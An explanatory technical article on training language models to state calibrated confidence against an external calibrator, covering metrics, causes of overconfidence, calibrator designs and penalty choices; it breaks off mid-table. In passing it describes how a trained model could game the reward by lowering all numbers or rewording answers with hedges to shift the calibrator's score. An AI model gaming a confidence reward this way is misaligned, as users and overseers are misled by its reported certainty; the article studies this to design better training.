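# Training a language model to state calibrated confidence by rewarding agreement with an external calibrator

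## Stated confidence and the idea of training it against a calibrator

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and it can write a probability in the same way. If asked to answer a question and say how likely its answer is to be right, it might write "0.9" after the answer. That number is the model's stated confidence, which most papers call verbalised confidence. It is easy to obtain and requires no access to the model's internals, so it works even on commercial models that return only text. Software can use it to pass doubtful answers to a person or a stronger model and let the others through, but the number is usually too high.

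One remedy is to train the model against a second predictor, the external calibrator, which estimates the chance that a given answer to a given question is correct. During training, the model's reward falls as its stated confidence moves away from that estimate. Afterwards, the developers remove the calibrator, and the model has to state a sensible confidence level without it.

### Measuring stated confidence

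The stated confidence, c, is a number from 0 to 1, and the outcome, y, is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) uses a typical prompt, in which the model must give c as a decimal on a single line next to the answer. In an invented example, a model answers ten questions and states a confidence of either 0.9 or 0.7 each time.

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
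|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence c | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Outcome y | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Calibration means that answers with confidence c are right a fraction c of the time. This model is miscalibrated at both levels, since its 0.9 answers are right 60% of the time and its 0.7 answers 40%. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers into bins of similar confidence and averages the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the bin's share of the answers. Here that gives 0.5 × |0.9 − 0.6| + 0.5 × |0.7 − 0.4| = 0.30. The result depends on the number of bins, which is one reason *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the Brier score as its main measure.

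The Brier score is the mean of (c − y)² over all answers, where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. At a confidence of 0.9, the squared error is 0.01 for a right answer and 0.81 for a wrong one. At 0.7, it is 0.09 and 0.49. The squared errors for the ten answers add up to 3.30, so the Brier score is 0.33.

Unlike those two numbers, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) isolates discrimination, the ability of confidence to rank right answers above wrong ones. It is the fraction of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with a tie counted as half. Five right and five wrong answers make 25 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 9, lower in 4 and equal in 12, so AUROC is (9 + 6) / 25 = 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

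A model can score well on some of these measures and badly on others. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, point out that a constant confidence equal to overall accuracy has zero ECE. A model that wrote 0.5 beside all ten answers above would score ECE 0 and Brier 0.25, better than the original on both. But its AUROC would be 0.5, so nobody could use its confidence to decide which answers to check.

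### How far off current models are

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra forecast its chances of settling open conjectures in geometric analysis and then attempt them. On the 87 problems that remained after an audit, the mean forecast was 0.617, but the model solved only 9, a rate of 0.103. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.513, and the Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 0.5 would score. Although the forecasts were far too high, they still ranked the problems usefully, with an AUROC of 0.714.

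The design inflates that gap somewhat. The model chose the problems and kept only those to which it gave at least a 50% chance of success, and any noisy forecaster looks overconfident if it keeps only its high forecasts. It also gave its forecasts before trying the problems, so they don't measure confidence in a finished answer. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, does test confidence in finished answers. The top entry on its leaderboard gets 54.8% of them right, with a calibration error of 39 percentage points (a root-mean-square measure related to ECE). The questions are unusually hard because contributors had to write ones that stumped several leading models.

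Results were more mixed on a less adversarial test, in which ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 had a Brier score of 0.103, about level with a human volunteer's 0.105, and was, if anything, underconfident. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Five of the models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence. So overconfidence is common but not universal, and larger models were less overconfident within each family tested.

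### Why the number tends to be too high

Next-token training is part of the explanation. In this first and longest stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of human text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that this teaches a model how people express confidence, but not how often they are right when they express it. The argument is plausible but hard to test in isolation. Wang and colleagues sampled three open models and found that fewer than 5% of responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and that wrong answers clustered at the same few high values as right ones. But those models had also gone through later stages of training, which may have contributed to the pattern.

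Asking for a number may itself make overconfidence worse. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model expressed certainty on 14% of questions that called for uncertainty when it answered in words, and on 80% when it had to choose a number.

Preference training is a second source of overconfidence. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to score well with the reward model. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested how stated confidence affects reward models by giving them two copies of the same response, one with a random high confidence score (7 to 10) and one with a random low score (0 to 3). The reward models consistently favoured the high-confidence copy, even when the response was one that people had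 rejected. A language model trained with such a reward model is therefore rewarded for stating higher confidence. The paper also tested two model families on a common-sense quiz before and after preference training, and in both families the later version's stated confidence was concentrated at the top of the scale.

Another cause of poor calibration, in reasoning models, is reinforcement learning that gives a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns the same reward as knowledge, "I don't know" earns the same as an error, and stated confidence does not affect the reward. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, but the trained model had an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, the same scores it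 would get by writing 1.0 after every answer. On six other datasets, accuracy barely changed and ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports a similar contrast for Qwen3-4B. On the same data, supervised fine-tuning (training the model to reproduce given target text) produced well-calibrated confidence, while reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation (DPO, which trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected response) made calibration worse. The DPO pairs contrasted correct answers with wrong or empty ones and did not target confidence, so the result is evidence that ordinary preference training harms calibration, but it does not show that DPO would fail if used to improve it.

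The model may still have information about whether its answers are correct. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces much of the inflation to a small set of internal components that produce the stated confidence but respond little to correctness. Intervening on only ten of them greatly improved calibration. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) interprets its own experiments similarly, concluding that the pretrained model already contains a signal of correctness and that training improves how this signal is translated into the stated number. If this is right, the method can train the model to express a signal it already has. A reward on c could not easily create that signal in a model that lacked it.

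### The method on one question

Suppose a model is asked the length of a little-known river. It answers "412 km" and states a confidence of c = 0.9. The calibrator, which might be a separate classifier or a small probe that reads the model's activations, has learned from many graded answers. It returns g = 0.6, meaning that about six in ten answers that look like this one are correct.

A simple penalty for the gap between the model's stated confidence c and the calibrator's estimate g is −(c − g)². Suppose the model answers a question about the length of an obscure river, and the calibrator's estimate is 0.6. A response that states 0.9 loses 0.09. Another sampled response that gives the same length but states 0.8 loses 0.04, and a third that states 0.6 loses nothing. The training step makes the responses with smaller losses more probable, either through online reinforcement learning or by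 turning them into preference pairs for DPO. Training repeats this over thousands of questions, with every kind of answer. Afterwards, the model should state about 0.6 on the next question about an obscure river without the calibrator.

The main question is whether the model will internalise the calibrator's signal. It does so if it reduces its average penalty by learning whatever features made the calibrator doubtful. But it can also reduce the penalty by writing lower numbers everywhere. On the ten answers in the table, subtracting 0.3 from every number would bring ECE to zero and leave AUROC at 0.60.

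The model also learns the calibrator's errors. If the true probability that the river answer is right is 0.3 and the calibrator returns 0.6, successful training teaches the model to state 0.6.

The stated confidence c can also be scored directly against the outcome y, without a calibrator, as Damani and colleagues do in a method called RLCR. For a single question, though, y is only 0 or 1. If 412 km happens to be right, the reward pushes c towards 1, and if it is wrong, towards 0. These pushes balance at p only over many similar questions, and only if the reward is suitable (a proper scoring rule). A calibrator gives a graded target for each question, and it can score answers that nobody has checked. But any bias in g carries over to c, and it is not obvious in advance which method will work better.

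### Rescaling, running a calibrator alongside, and training

People often confuse this method with two simpler ones that leave the model as it is.

Rescaling adjusts a model's stated confidence after the model produces it. For the ten answers, a rule that turns every 0.9 into 0.6 and every 0.7 into 0.4 reduces ECE to zero and the Brier score from 0.33 to 0.24, though these figures are flattering because the rule was fitted to the same answers. AUROC stays at 0.60 because the order of the answers does not change. A common version, temperature scaling, fits a single parameter on held-out data. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) applied it to gpt-3.5-turbo's stated confidence on a set of science questions, and ECE fell from 0.234 to 0.084, a large improvement for one parameter. Training a model to fix its confidence should have to beat rescaling, specifically on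 discrimination.

Running a calibrator beside the model means reporting g and ignoring c. This can improve the ranking of answers, since the calibrator may give different scores to two answers that the model rated 0.9. In the HotpotQA experiment, a separate classifier trained on right and wrong answers from the reinforcement-trained model reached an ECE of 0.07 and an AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.37 and 0.50 for the model's own stated confidence. The drawback is the extra computation, because the classifier was itself a 7-billion-parameter model and has to run on every answer the system gives.

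Training the model to state the confidence score changes the model's weights. The calibrator then adds computation only during training, and the user gets the score in the same output as the answer.

### Origins, and which parts exist

Training a model to state probabilities goes back to *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022), which used supervised fine-tuning with targets based on ground-truth accuracy. A year later Tian and colleagues tested prompting alone on ChatGPT, GPT-4, two Claude models and Llama 2. They compared the calibration of the model's stated probability with that of the answer's frequency among ten samples. For gpt-3.5-turbo on trivia questions, ECE was 0.068 for the stated probability and 0.140 for the frequency. Asking for four guesses, each with its own probability, cut ECE on the science questions from 0.234 to 0.065. On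 TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around popular misconceptions, it cut ECE from 0.389 to 0.203, which is still a large error.

Later work has built several parts of the calibrator method, mostly in separate experiments. Damani and colleagues train stated confidence online, but against outcomes rather than a calibrator. *ConfTuner* (2025) also uses graded correctness, applying a Brier score to the probabilities the model assigns to a fixed set of confidence tokens. *Direct Confidence Alignment* (2025) includes the preference-training part, using DPO to bring stated confidence into line with a second estimate, but that estimate is the model's own internal confidence, which can be wrong where the stated confidence is wrong.

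*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) uses the agreement among a model's repeated answers as the training target. Its pre-registered experiment on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, gave a negative result, and the version that worked came afterwards. Wang and colleagues sample 50 answers per question, average the success rate with the outcome of the individual answer, and fine-tune on the result before reinforcement learning begins. This success rate is a crude calibrator, and it can be calculated only when someone can grade the samples.

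Leng and colleagues come closest to using an outside judge during online training. In one of their two methods, a reward model rates the answer with the confidence removed, and they add a term to the reward proportional to (rating − running average) × (c − 0.5). This term is linear in c, so an above-average answer earns the most at c = 1 and a below-average one at c = 0. The term can push confidence up or down, but it doesn't favor an intermediate value such as 0.6. None of these six projects combines a separate calibrator trained on correctness, a penalty on the gap between c and g, and a test of the model after the calibrator is removed.

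## Building the external calibrator

Building an external calibrator usually takes several thousand questions with known answers, an automatic way to grade responses, and, for recent designs, a few hours on a handful of GPUs.

### Fitting, recalibrating and testing

The developers first run the model they intend to train on questions with known answers and keep its full responses. They use that model's responses because a calibrator trained on other models' answers transfers only in part. *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) trained a calibrator of the same name on responses from seven models and tested it on four open models outside that group. The calibrator still ranked their answers well, with an AUROC of 0.81, but its confidence estimates were poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.259. The questions should be moderately difficult, because a classifier learns little when nearly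 every answer is right. Hayes and colleagues favoured benchmarks on which strong models score between 20% and 80%.

A grader then assigns each answer an outcome y. String matching is enough for short answers. For longer ones, *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) used a judge model with access to the correct answer. The calibrator will also learn any systematic mistakes the grader makes.

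The graded answers are split into three sets: one to fit the predictor, one to recalibrate it and one to test it. Xiao and colleagues used 70%, 5% and 25% of roughly 14,000 answers per model. All answers to the same question must stay in the same set. Otherwise, the calibrator can be tested on questions from its fitting data, which can make its test results better than its performance on new questions.

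Fitting usually means minimising the cross-entropy, −[y log g + (1 − y) log(1 − g)]. If answers of a certain kind are right 60% of the time, their average loss is lowest at g = 0.6, so the predictor can learn probabilities from yes-or-no grades. In practice, its probabilities are often miscalibrated. Xiao and colleagues' calibrator had an ECE of 0.146 when they updated it on one example at a time and 0.025 when they used 16 examples per update, even though the one-example version classified slightly more answers correctly.

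Recalibration can correct this kind of error by fitting a curve that maps the predictor's raw score, s, to the frequency of right answers in the second set, then using the curve to adjust s.

Platt scaling maps a raw score s to g = σ(as + b), an S-shaped curve where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and fits only a and b. With a = 4 and b = −2.4, a raw score of 0.9 becomes 0.77 and a raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.40. As long as a is positive, the order of the answers stays the same, and so does AUROC. The drawback is that the curve has a fixed shape. In this example, even a raw score of 1 becomes only 0.83, however reliable the top answers are. Applying the formula to the log-odds of s, log(s/(1 − s)), removes this limit.

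Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher raw score should never mean a lower chance of being right. It sorts the held-out answers by score, and wherever the success rate falls from one group to the next, it merges the two groups and gives them their average. Suppose eight answers, from the lowest score to the highest, have outcomes 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The third and fourth are out of order, so both become 0.5, and the same happens to the fifth and sixth. The fitted values are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. This curve can take any rising shape, but it needs more data than Platt scaling. In this example, it assigns certainty after only two right answers at the top. It also creates ties, which lowered Pinocchio's AUROC slightly in one test, from 0.874 to 0.866.

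With about 100 labelled answers per model, Platt scaling cut Pinocchio's ECE on the four unseen models from 0.259 to 0.076, and isotonic regression cut it to 0.058. But the same methods can slightly worsen the calibration of a predictor that is already well calibrated. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, Platt scaling raised the ECE of Xiao and colleagues' calibrators by an average of 0.013, and isotonic regression by 0.005.

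The finished calibrator then labels the answers on which the language model will train. The questions behind those answers should not have been used to fit the calibrator, because a large classifier can partly memorise its fitting data. For example, it might score the answer "412 km" to a question about an obscure river at 0.6 if the question is new, but at 0.97 if the fitting set included that answer marked correct. With memorised scores like the second, the language model would train on something close to the raw outcome instead of a graded probability. Recalibration can't fix this, because its curve describes scores on unseen questions. This is an inference from how classifiers overfit, and the size of the effect in this method is unknown.

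If graded questions are scarce, the developers can divide them into five groups and fit five calibrators, each on a different set of four groups. Each calibrator then labels the group left out of its training. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) looks for correctness signals inside diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage at once. It fits its predictors using the same five-way split and keeps all attempts at a problem in the same group.

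### Four kinds of calibrator

| Kind | Input | Cost of scoring one answer | Graded answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-reading model | Question and answer | One pass through a small language model | Needed for fitting |
| Probe | The model's hidden activations | Almost nothing once the model has answered | Needed for fitting |
| Agreement among samples | Several answers to the same question | Several more full answers | Needed only for recalibration |
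| Fact-checker with retrieval | Answer and documents found by search | Searches, plus a model call for each claim | Needed only for recalibration |

**Text-reading models.** *Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only* (Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) introduced APRICOT, an early calibrator of this kind. APRICOT is DeBERTaV3, a small language model, fine-tuned to predict a confidence from the text of a question and an answer. The training target for each question was the answering model's accuracy on a group of similar questions. Most groups were small, often only three questions, so many targets were 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

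On TriviaQA, APRICOT reached an AUROC of 0.83 and an ECE of 0.09 for Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter model. The percentages that Vicuna stated had an AUROC of 0.52 and an ECE of 0.38. Using individual outcomes as targets instead of grouped ones gave an AUROC of 0.81 and an ECE of 0.16, so grouping mainly helped calibration. The gain over stated confidence was smaller for GPT-3.5. APRICOT ranked its answers better, with an AUROC of 0.72 against 0.63, but had a worse ECE, 0.06 against 0.01.

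Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to predict whether a response was correct, and took g from the probability it gave to the word "yes". They trained one calibrator on answers from eight models and compared it with eight specialised ones, each trained on a single model's answers. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, the shared calibrator had an average AUROC of 0.866, against 0.825 for the specialised ones, and both had an ECE of about 0.025. So answers from other models are useful extra data, even for developers who want to train only one model. However, the shared calibrator was trained on eight times as many answers as each specialised one, so the gain may come from the number of answers as much as their variety.

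Pinocchio uses a similar design with newer models and harder questions. Hayes and colleagues trained it on 32,419 responses to questions from 20 benchmarks, some with images. They highlight an AUROC of 0.88 for Pinocchio, compared with 0.65 for the model's own stated confidence. The main results table gives slightly lower figures of 0.863 and 0.610. It also includes a baseline that combines stated confidence with response length, which gets 0.649. The gap between Pinocchio and stated confidence is large in both sets of figures.

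A calibrator with 0.8 billion parameters did about as well as the one with 8 billion. Training on graded answers seems to matter much more than size, since GPT-5-mini, which had no such training, scored 0.532 when prompted to judge the same responses. The method of reading out the probability also mattered. In a separate comparison, Pinocchio reached 0.859 when Hayes and colleagues took g from its token probabilities, but only 0.749 when they had it write a number.

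Pinocchio's input also includes the names of the benchmark and the answering model, and without them its AUROC falls from 0.863 to 0.813. Developers who want a model to internalise g should probably leave out the benchmark name, because users' questions don't come with one and the model couldn't reproduce that part of the signal.

**Probes.** A probe takes a vector h of the model's hidden activations and computes g = σ(w·h + b), with learned weights w and constant b. More complicated classifiers seem to add little. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that linear probes did best, and *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) found no difference between linear probes and small two-layer networks. The training label can be a single outcome or the model's accuracy over several samples. One version in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language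 Models* (2026) uses accuracy over 50 samples.

Probe performance varies widely with the model and the task. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), probes on an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model reached an AUROC of about 0.76 before the model had begun to reason. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the best probe for correctness on multiple-choice questions reached only 0.59. In the forecasting study, calibration also depended on how the probe combined activations from different tokens. Two methods ranked answers equally well, but one was persistently overconfident.

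A probe also suits this method because its signal comes from the model's own activations, so training only has to teach the model to express that signal. Ulmer and colleagues describe a similar method from 2022, in which Mielke and colleagues trained a calibrator on a dialogue model's hidden states and used its predictions to fine-tune the model to express different levels of confidence.

**Agreement among samples.** If a model answers the river question ten times and writes 412 km seven times, 380 km twice and 500 km once, the agreement scores are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Semantic entropy is a related measure that gives one number for the whole question. It equals −Σ pₖ log pₖ, where the answers are grouped by meaning and pₖ is the share in group k. Here it is 0.80, and a higher value means more uncertainty.

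Agreement between sampled answers fails as a measure of confidence when a model makes the same mistake every time. Hayes and colleagues drew ten answers from Llama-3.1-8B to each of 700 hard questions. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.476, slightly worse than chance, while Pinocchio had 0.811 on the same responses. Drawing 40 answers did not help. The same code reached 0.740 on TriviaQA, so the failure is specific to certain questions. Part of the failure may come from the tool that groups answers by meaning, which was built for pairs of short sentences and works poorly on long solutions. When questions have short final answers, developers can compare those directly instead.

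Another sampling method, SPUQ, beat Pinocchio on two of the seven benchmarks in that test, OmniMath and SimpleQA. But Llama answered only 6 of 100 questions correctly on OmniMath and 2 of 100 on SimpleQA, so the result depends on very few correct answers.

The main objection to repeated sampling is usually the compute it requires. This matters less in online reinforcement learning, which often samples several responses to each question anyway.

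**Fact-checkers.** A fact-checker splits an answer into claims, searches for documents about each one and judges whether they support it. LoVeC, a method for training models to state confidence in long answers, uses one. None of the comparisons above includes a fact-checker, so they give no AUROC for one. When the documents clearly support or contradict a claim, the verdict will be close to 0 or 1, and training on it will resemble training on outcomes. A fact-checker is most useful for answers that nobody has graded, but it is little help with an original mathematical problem or a private document.

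### Whether a model is the best judge of its own answers

The obvious base for a text-reading calibrator is a copy of the model to be trained, since it might have information about its own reliability that other models lack. Xiao and colleagues tested this idea by fine-tuning Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict whether their own and each other's answers on MMLU were correct.

When the predictors could read the answers, Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did, with an AUROC of 0.875 against 0.788. Qwen is the stronger model on MMLU, so it may have known more of the answers. Xiao and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the answers hidden. Llama then predicted its own correctness with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. But Llama was right on 78.3% of MMLU, so a predictor that always said "right" would be about as accurate. The AUROCs are more informative,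 and they were also close, at 0.747 for Llama and 0.753 for Qwen. Qwen did have a small advantage in predicting its own correctness (0.763 against 0.732), but across five model families they found no consistent benefit from self-prediction.

In a comparison of five smaller models without fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B was the best predictor of correctness for all five, including itself. It predicted the correctness of Mistral-7B's answers with an AUROC of 0.844, compared with 0.633 when Mistral-7B predicted its own.

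This is good evidence that developers lose little by using a different model as the calibrator. It is weaker evidence that models have no private signal, because fine-tuning may fail to bring out a signal that a probe could find. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) proposes testing this more directly by comparing probes on the answering model's hidden states with probes on another model's states for the same question. Results are mixed on whether models can predict their own behaviour, rather than their correctness. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no advantage for models trained on data about themselves, but *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own answers were more informative than other models' explanations.

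A stronger calibrator also has a drawback in this method. Qwen may give a low score to one of Llama's answers because Qwen can answer the question correctly. Llama can't, so at best it can learn to state lower confidence on similar questions.

### Hard questions and right answers

A calibrator can reach a high AUROC without distinguishing right from wrong answers to the same question. Suppose a model answers an easy question and a hard question ten times each, and is right nine times on the easy one and once on the hard one. A calibrator that ignores the answers gives 0.9 to every answer to the easy question and 0.1 to every answer to the hard one. Its ECE is zero. Of the 100 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, it orders 81 correctly, ties 18 and gets 1 wrong, so its AUROC is 0.90 overall, although it is only 0.5, or chance, within each question.

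Calculating AUROC separately for the answers to each question, then averaging over questions, reveals this. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* uses such a measure, and Hayes and colleagues applied one to Pinocchio, using 397 questions that some models answered correctly and others incorrectly. Pinocchio's AUROC within questions was 0.726, well above chance but well below its overall 0.863. It might have favoured the stronger models, whose names it could see. To check, the researchers paired each answer with the other models' names. The scores still tracked correctness, with an AUROC of 0.705.

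Their ablation of the input supports the same conclusion. Leaving the question blank lowered AUROC only from 0.863 to 0.805, so the response alone provides most of the signal. But a long response often reveals the question, and they did not test removing the response instead.

Xiao and colleagues trained separate calibrators for different kinds of input. For Llama3.1-8B's answers on MMLU, their shared calibrator had an AUROC of 0.781 with the question alone, 0.852 with the chosen option added, and 0.890 with the full response. So most of the ability to rank answers on MMLU comes from recognising hard questions.

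Some calibrators rely on a signal that can't separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. Semantic entropy is the same for every answer to a question, and APRICOT's target is the same for every answer in a group of questions. APRICOT improved when it could read the answer, but its targets did little to train it to separate right answers from wrong ones on the same topic.

A calibrator that can only recognise hard questions is enough for deciding whether to send a question to a stronger model before answering it. It can also be enough for training stated confidence when the model gives nearly the same answer every time, because the success rate on the question is then close to the chance that this answer is right. The calibrator must be able to compare answers to the same question if it is used to choose the best of several, or to train on varied samples so that the model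 states different confidence for different answers. For example, if a question-only calibrator gives a question 0.6, the answers "412 km" and "380 km" would both have a target of 0.6, and the model would learn to state its average success rate for either one.

### Choosing a calibrator

A poor ECE alone is no reason to reject a calibrator, because calibration is the easiest property to repair. Pinocchio's raw ECE of 0.107 was worse than the 0.009 that isotonic regression achieved on plain stated confidence, but its Brier score was much better (0.164 against 0.231) because it separated right answers from wrong ones. The raw ECE must still be reduced before training, since the gap penalty uses the value of g itself.

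Ranking deserves more weight, because recalibration can't add information that the score lacks. If a calibrator ranks answers no better than the model's stated confidence does, it offers little beyond what rescaling that confidence would. An average AUROC can hide large differences between subjects. Pinocchio's AUROC ranged from 0.958 on LiveBench, a frequently updated set of mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, to 0.557 on the part of *Humanity's Last Exam* with images. It was 0.653 on graduate-level science questions.

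The test set therefore has to cover the domain in which people will use the model. When Hayes and colleagues left five benchmarks out of training at a time, AUROC was nearly the same on those benchmarks (0.875) as on the rest (0.877). But related benchmarks usually remained in the training data, such as other sets of mathematics problems with diagrams. When they left out whole domains, ranking got worse and ECE rose to 0.271. Platt scaling with about 100 labels from the new domain brought ECE back to 0.050 but did not restore the ranking.

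Whether a calibrator resists changes in style is the hardest property to judge from published results. Hayes and colleagues removed words such as "maybe" and "I think" from every response, and AUROC hardly changed. Adding such words lowered it by 0.006 according to their table, or 0.019 according to their text. They take this as evidence that Pinocchio does not depend on hedging. But AUROC can't detect a change that affects all scores equally, and the added words also lowered the average predicted probability by 0.056. Under a gap penalty, a model could shift its own target by that much through wording alone, so it could learn to lower its penalty by rewording its answers. A better test is to rewrite the same answer in terse, hesitant and assured styles and measure how much g changes.

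## Choosing the reward

The developers must choose how much reward a response loses when its stated confidence c differs from the calibrator's estimate g. The squared gap, the absolute gap and a logarithmic penalty are all smallest when c equals g. They still lead to different results because the model doesn't have access to g, so it can only learn the confidence that gives the lowest average penalty across answers it can't tell apart.

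### What the model learns from each penalty

Suppose a model recognises questions about obscure rivers but can't tell its better answers from its worse ones, so it has to state the same confidence for every answer. The calibrator, which can tell them apart, gives g = 0.9 to 60% of the answers and g = 0.2 to the rest.

With the squared gap, the average loss is (c − m)² + v, where m and v are the mean and variance of g over these answers. Since v does not depend on c, the average loss is lowest at c = m, which is 0.62 here. With the absolute gap, the average loss is lowest at the median of g, which is 0.9 here, because raising c slightly reduces the loss on every answer with a higher g and increases it on every answer with a lower one. The average loss is then 0.28 if the model states 0.9 and 0.34 if it states 0.62.

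If the calibrator is accurate, 62% of these answers are right, so a model trained with the absolute gap would be overconfident by 28 percentage points. One advantage of the median is that rare, large errors barely move it. If the calibrator returned 0.6 for nine answers in ten but wrongly returned 0 for the tenth, the mean would drop to 0.54 while the median stayed at 0.6. Repairing the calibrator would be a better solution, however.

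The absolute gap is even less suitable for scoring confidence against outcomes, which are always 0 or 1. Suppose the model's answers are right with probability p = 0.7. If it states a confidence of 1, the gap is 0 on the right answers and 1 on the wrong ones, an average of 0.30. If it states 0.7, the gap is 0.3 on the right answers and 0.7 on the wrong ones, an average of 0.42. In general, the average gap for a stated confidence c is p + c(1 − 2p). This is linear in c, so the model minimizes the average gap by stating 1 when p is above 0.5 and 0 when it is below.

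If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model states confidence c, the squared gap between c and the outcome averages (c − p)² + p(1 − p). This is lowest at c = p, so the squared gap is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. At p = 0.7, stating 1 gives an average penalty of 0.30, and stating 0.7 gives 0.21. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that the reward in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, an absolute gap to a smoothed measure of accuracy, is not proper.

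The logarithmic score is also proper, and gives ln c for a right answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. With a calibrator, developers weight the two cases by g, so the reward is g ln c + (1 − g) ln(1 − c). Its average is highest when c equals the mean of g, as with the squared gap, but it penalizes extreme confidence much more. If g is 0.6 and the model's stated confidence rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the squared gap grows only from 0.09 to 0.15, while the logarithmic loss, measured from its lowest point, grows from 0.31 to 1.18. The logarithmic loss is infinite at c = 1, so developers have to clip c to a range such as 0.01 to 0.99.

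For a yes-or-no outcome, the logarithmic score equals ln(1 − |c − y|), but replacing y with g in that formula gives the wrong result. If g is 0.8 on three quarters of the answers and 0.4 on the rest, the model would do best by stating 0.8, even though the mean of g is 0.7.

Weighting by g works for any proper scoring rule. If R(c) is the reward for a right answer and W(c) the reward for a wrong one, the calibrator-based reward is gR(c) + (1 − g)W(c). Its average depends only on the mean of g, so the model learns to state that mean. For the squared score, this reward equals −(c − g)² − g(1 − g). The second term doesn't contain c, so it doesn't affect the best confidence for a given answer, though it does matter when training also changes the answers.

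| Penalty | What the model learns from g | What it learns from outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Squared gap | The mean of g | p |
| Absolute gap | The median of g | 1 if p is above 0.5, 0 if below |
| Logarithmic | The mean of g | p |

### Less noise, but a risk of bias

A calibrator has the advantage of giving a steadier reward. Suppose the model states a confidence of c = 0.9 for an answer that has a p = 0.6 chance of being right. The outcome-based Brier reward, −(c − y)², is −0.01 if the answer is right (y = 1) and −0.81 if it is wrong (y = 0), with a mean of −0.33. With an accurate calibrator, the reward is −(c − p)², which is −0.09 every time. The two averages differ by p(1 − p) = 0.24. This difference does not depend on c, so both rewards favour the same confidence in the long run.

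Over a small number of answers, an outcome-based reward can favour the less accurate confidence. When one of these answers is right, stating 0.9 earns 0.15 more than stating 0.6. When it is wrong, stating 0.6 earns 0.45 more. Since 60% of the answers are right, stating 0.6 earns only 0.09 more on average, and it takes about 43 graded answers for this average advantage to reach twice its standard error. Rewarding agreement with an accurate calibrator gives 0.6 the same 0.09 advantage on every answer.

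Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Before Answering*, use a reward between these two. Their model states its confidence before it answers. They sample a group of full responses to each question and penalise the squared gap between each stated confidence and the fraction of answers in the group that are correct. With 16 responses and p = 0.6, that fraction has a standard error of 0.12, compared with 0.49 for a single outcome. But the method requires answers that can be graded, and it gives every answer to a question the same confidence target.

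A model rewarded for agreeing with the calibrator g learns any bias in g, and more training doesn't correct it. Random errors in g do less harm, because they cancel out under the squared and logarithmic penalties if they average to zero and the model can't predict them.

The noise in outcomes averages out as the data grows, unlike a calibrator's bias. If 60% of answers are correct, the average of 24 outcomes has a standard error of 0.1. So, as a rough guide, a calibrator with a bias of 0.1 is more informative than outcomes only for kinds of questions with fewer than about 24 graded answers.

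Developers who have both the calibrator's estimate g and the outcome y can use a weighted average as the target, such as 0.8g + 0.2y. A bias of 0.1 in g then shrinks to 0.08, and the standard deviation due to the outcome falls from 0.49 to about 0.10. Wang and colleagues similarly average a question's success rate with the outcome of the individual answer.

### When a calibrated g trains a miscalibrated model

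A calibrator can have an ECE of zero and still be biased in a way that the model learns. Suppose the questions are split evenly between topics A and B, and the model gets 90% right on A and 50% right on B. Within each topic, g is unrelated to whether the answer is right.

| Topic | True accuracy | Share with g = 0.6 | Share with g = 0.8 | Mean of g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
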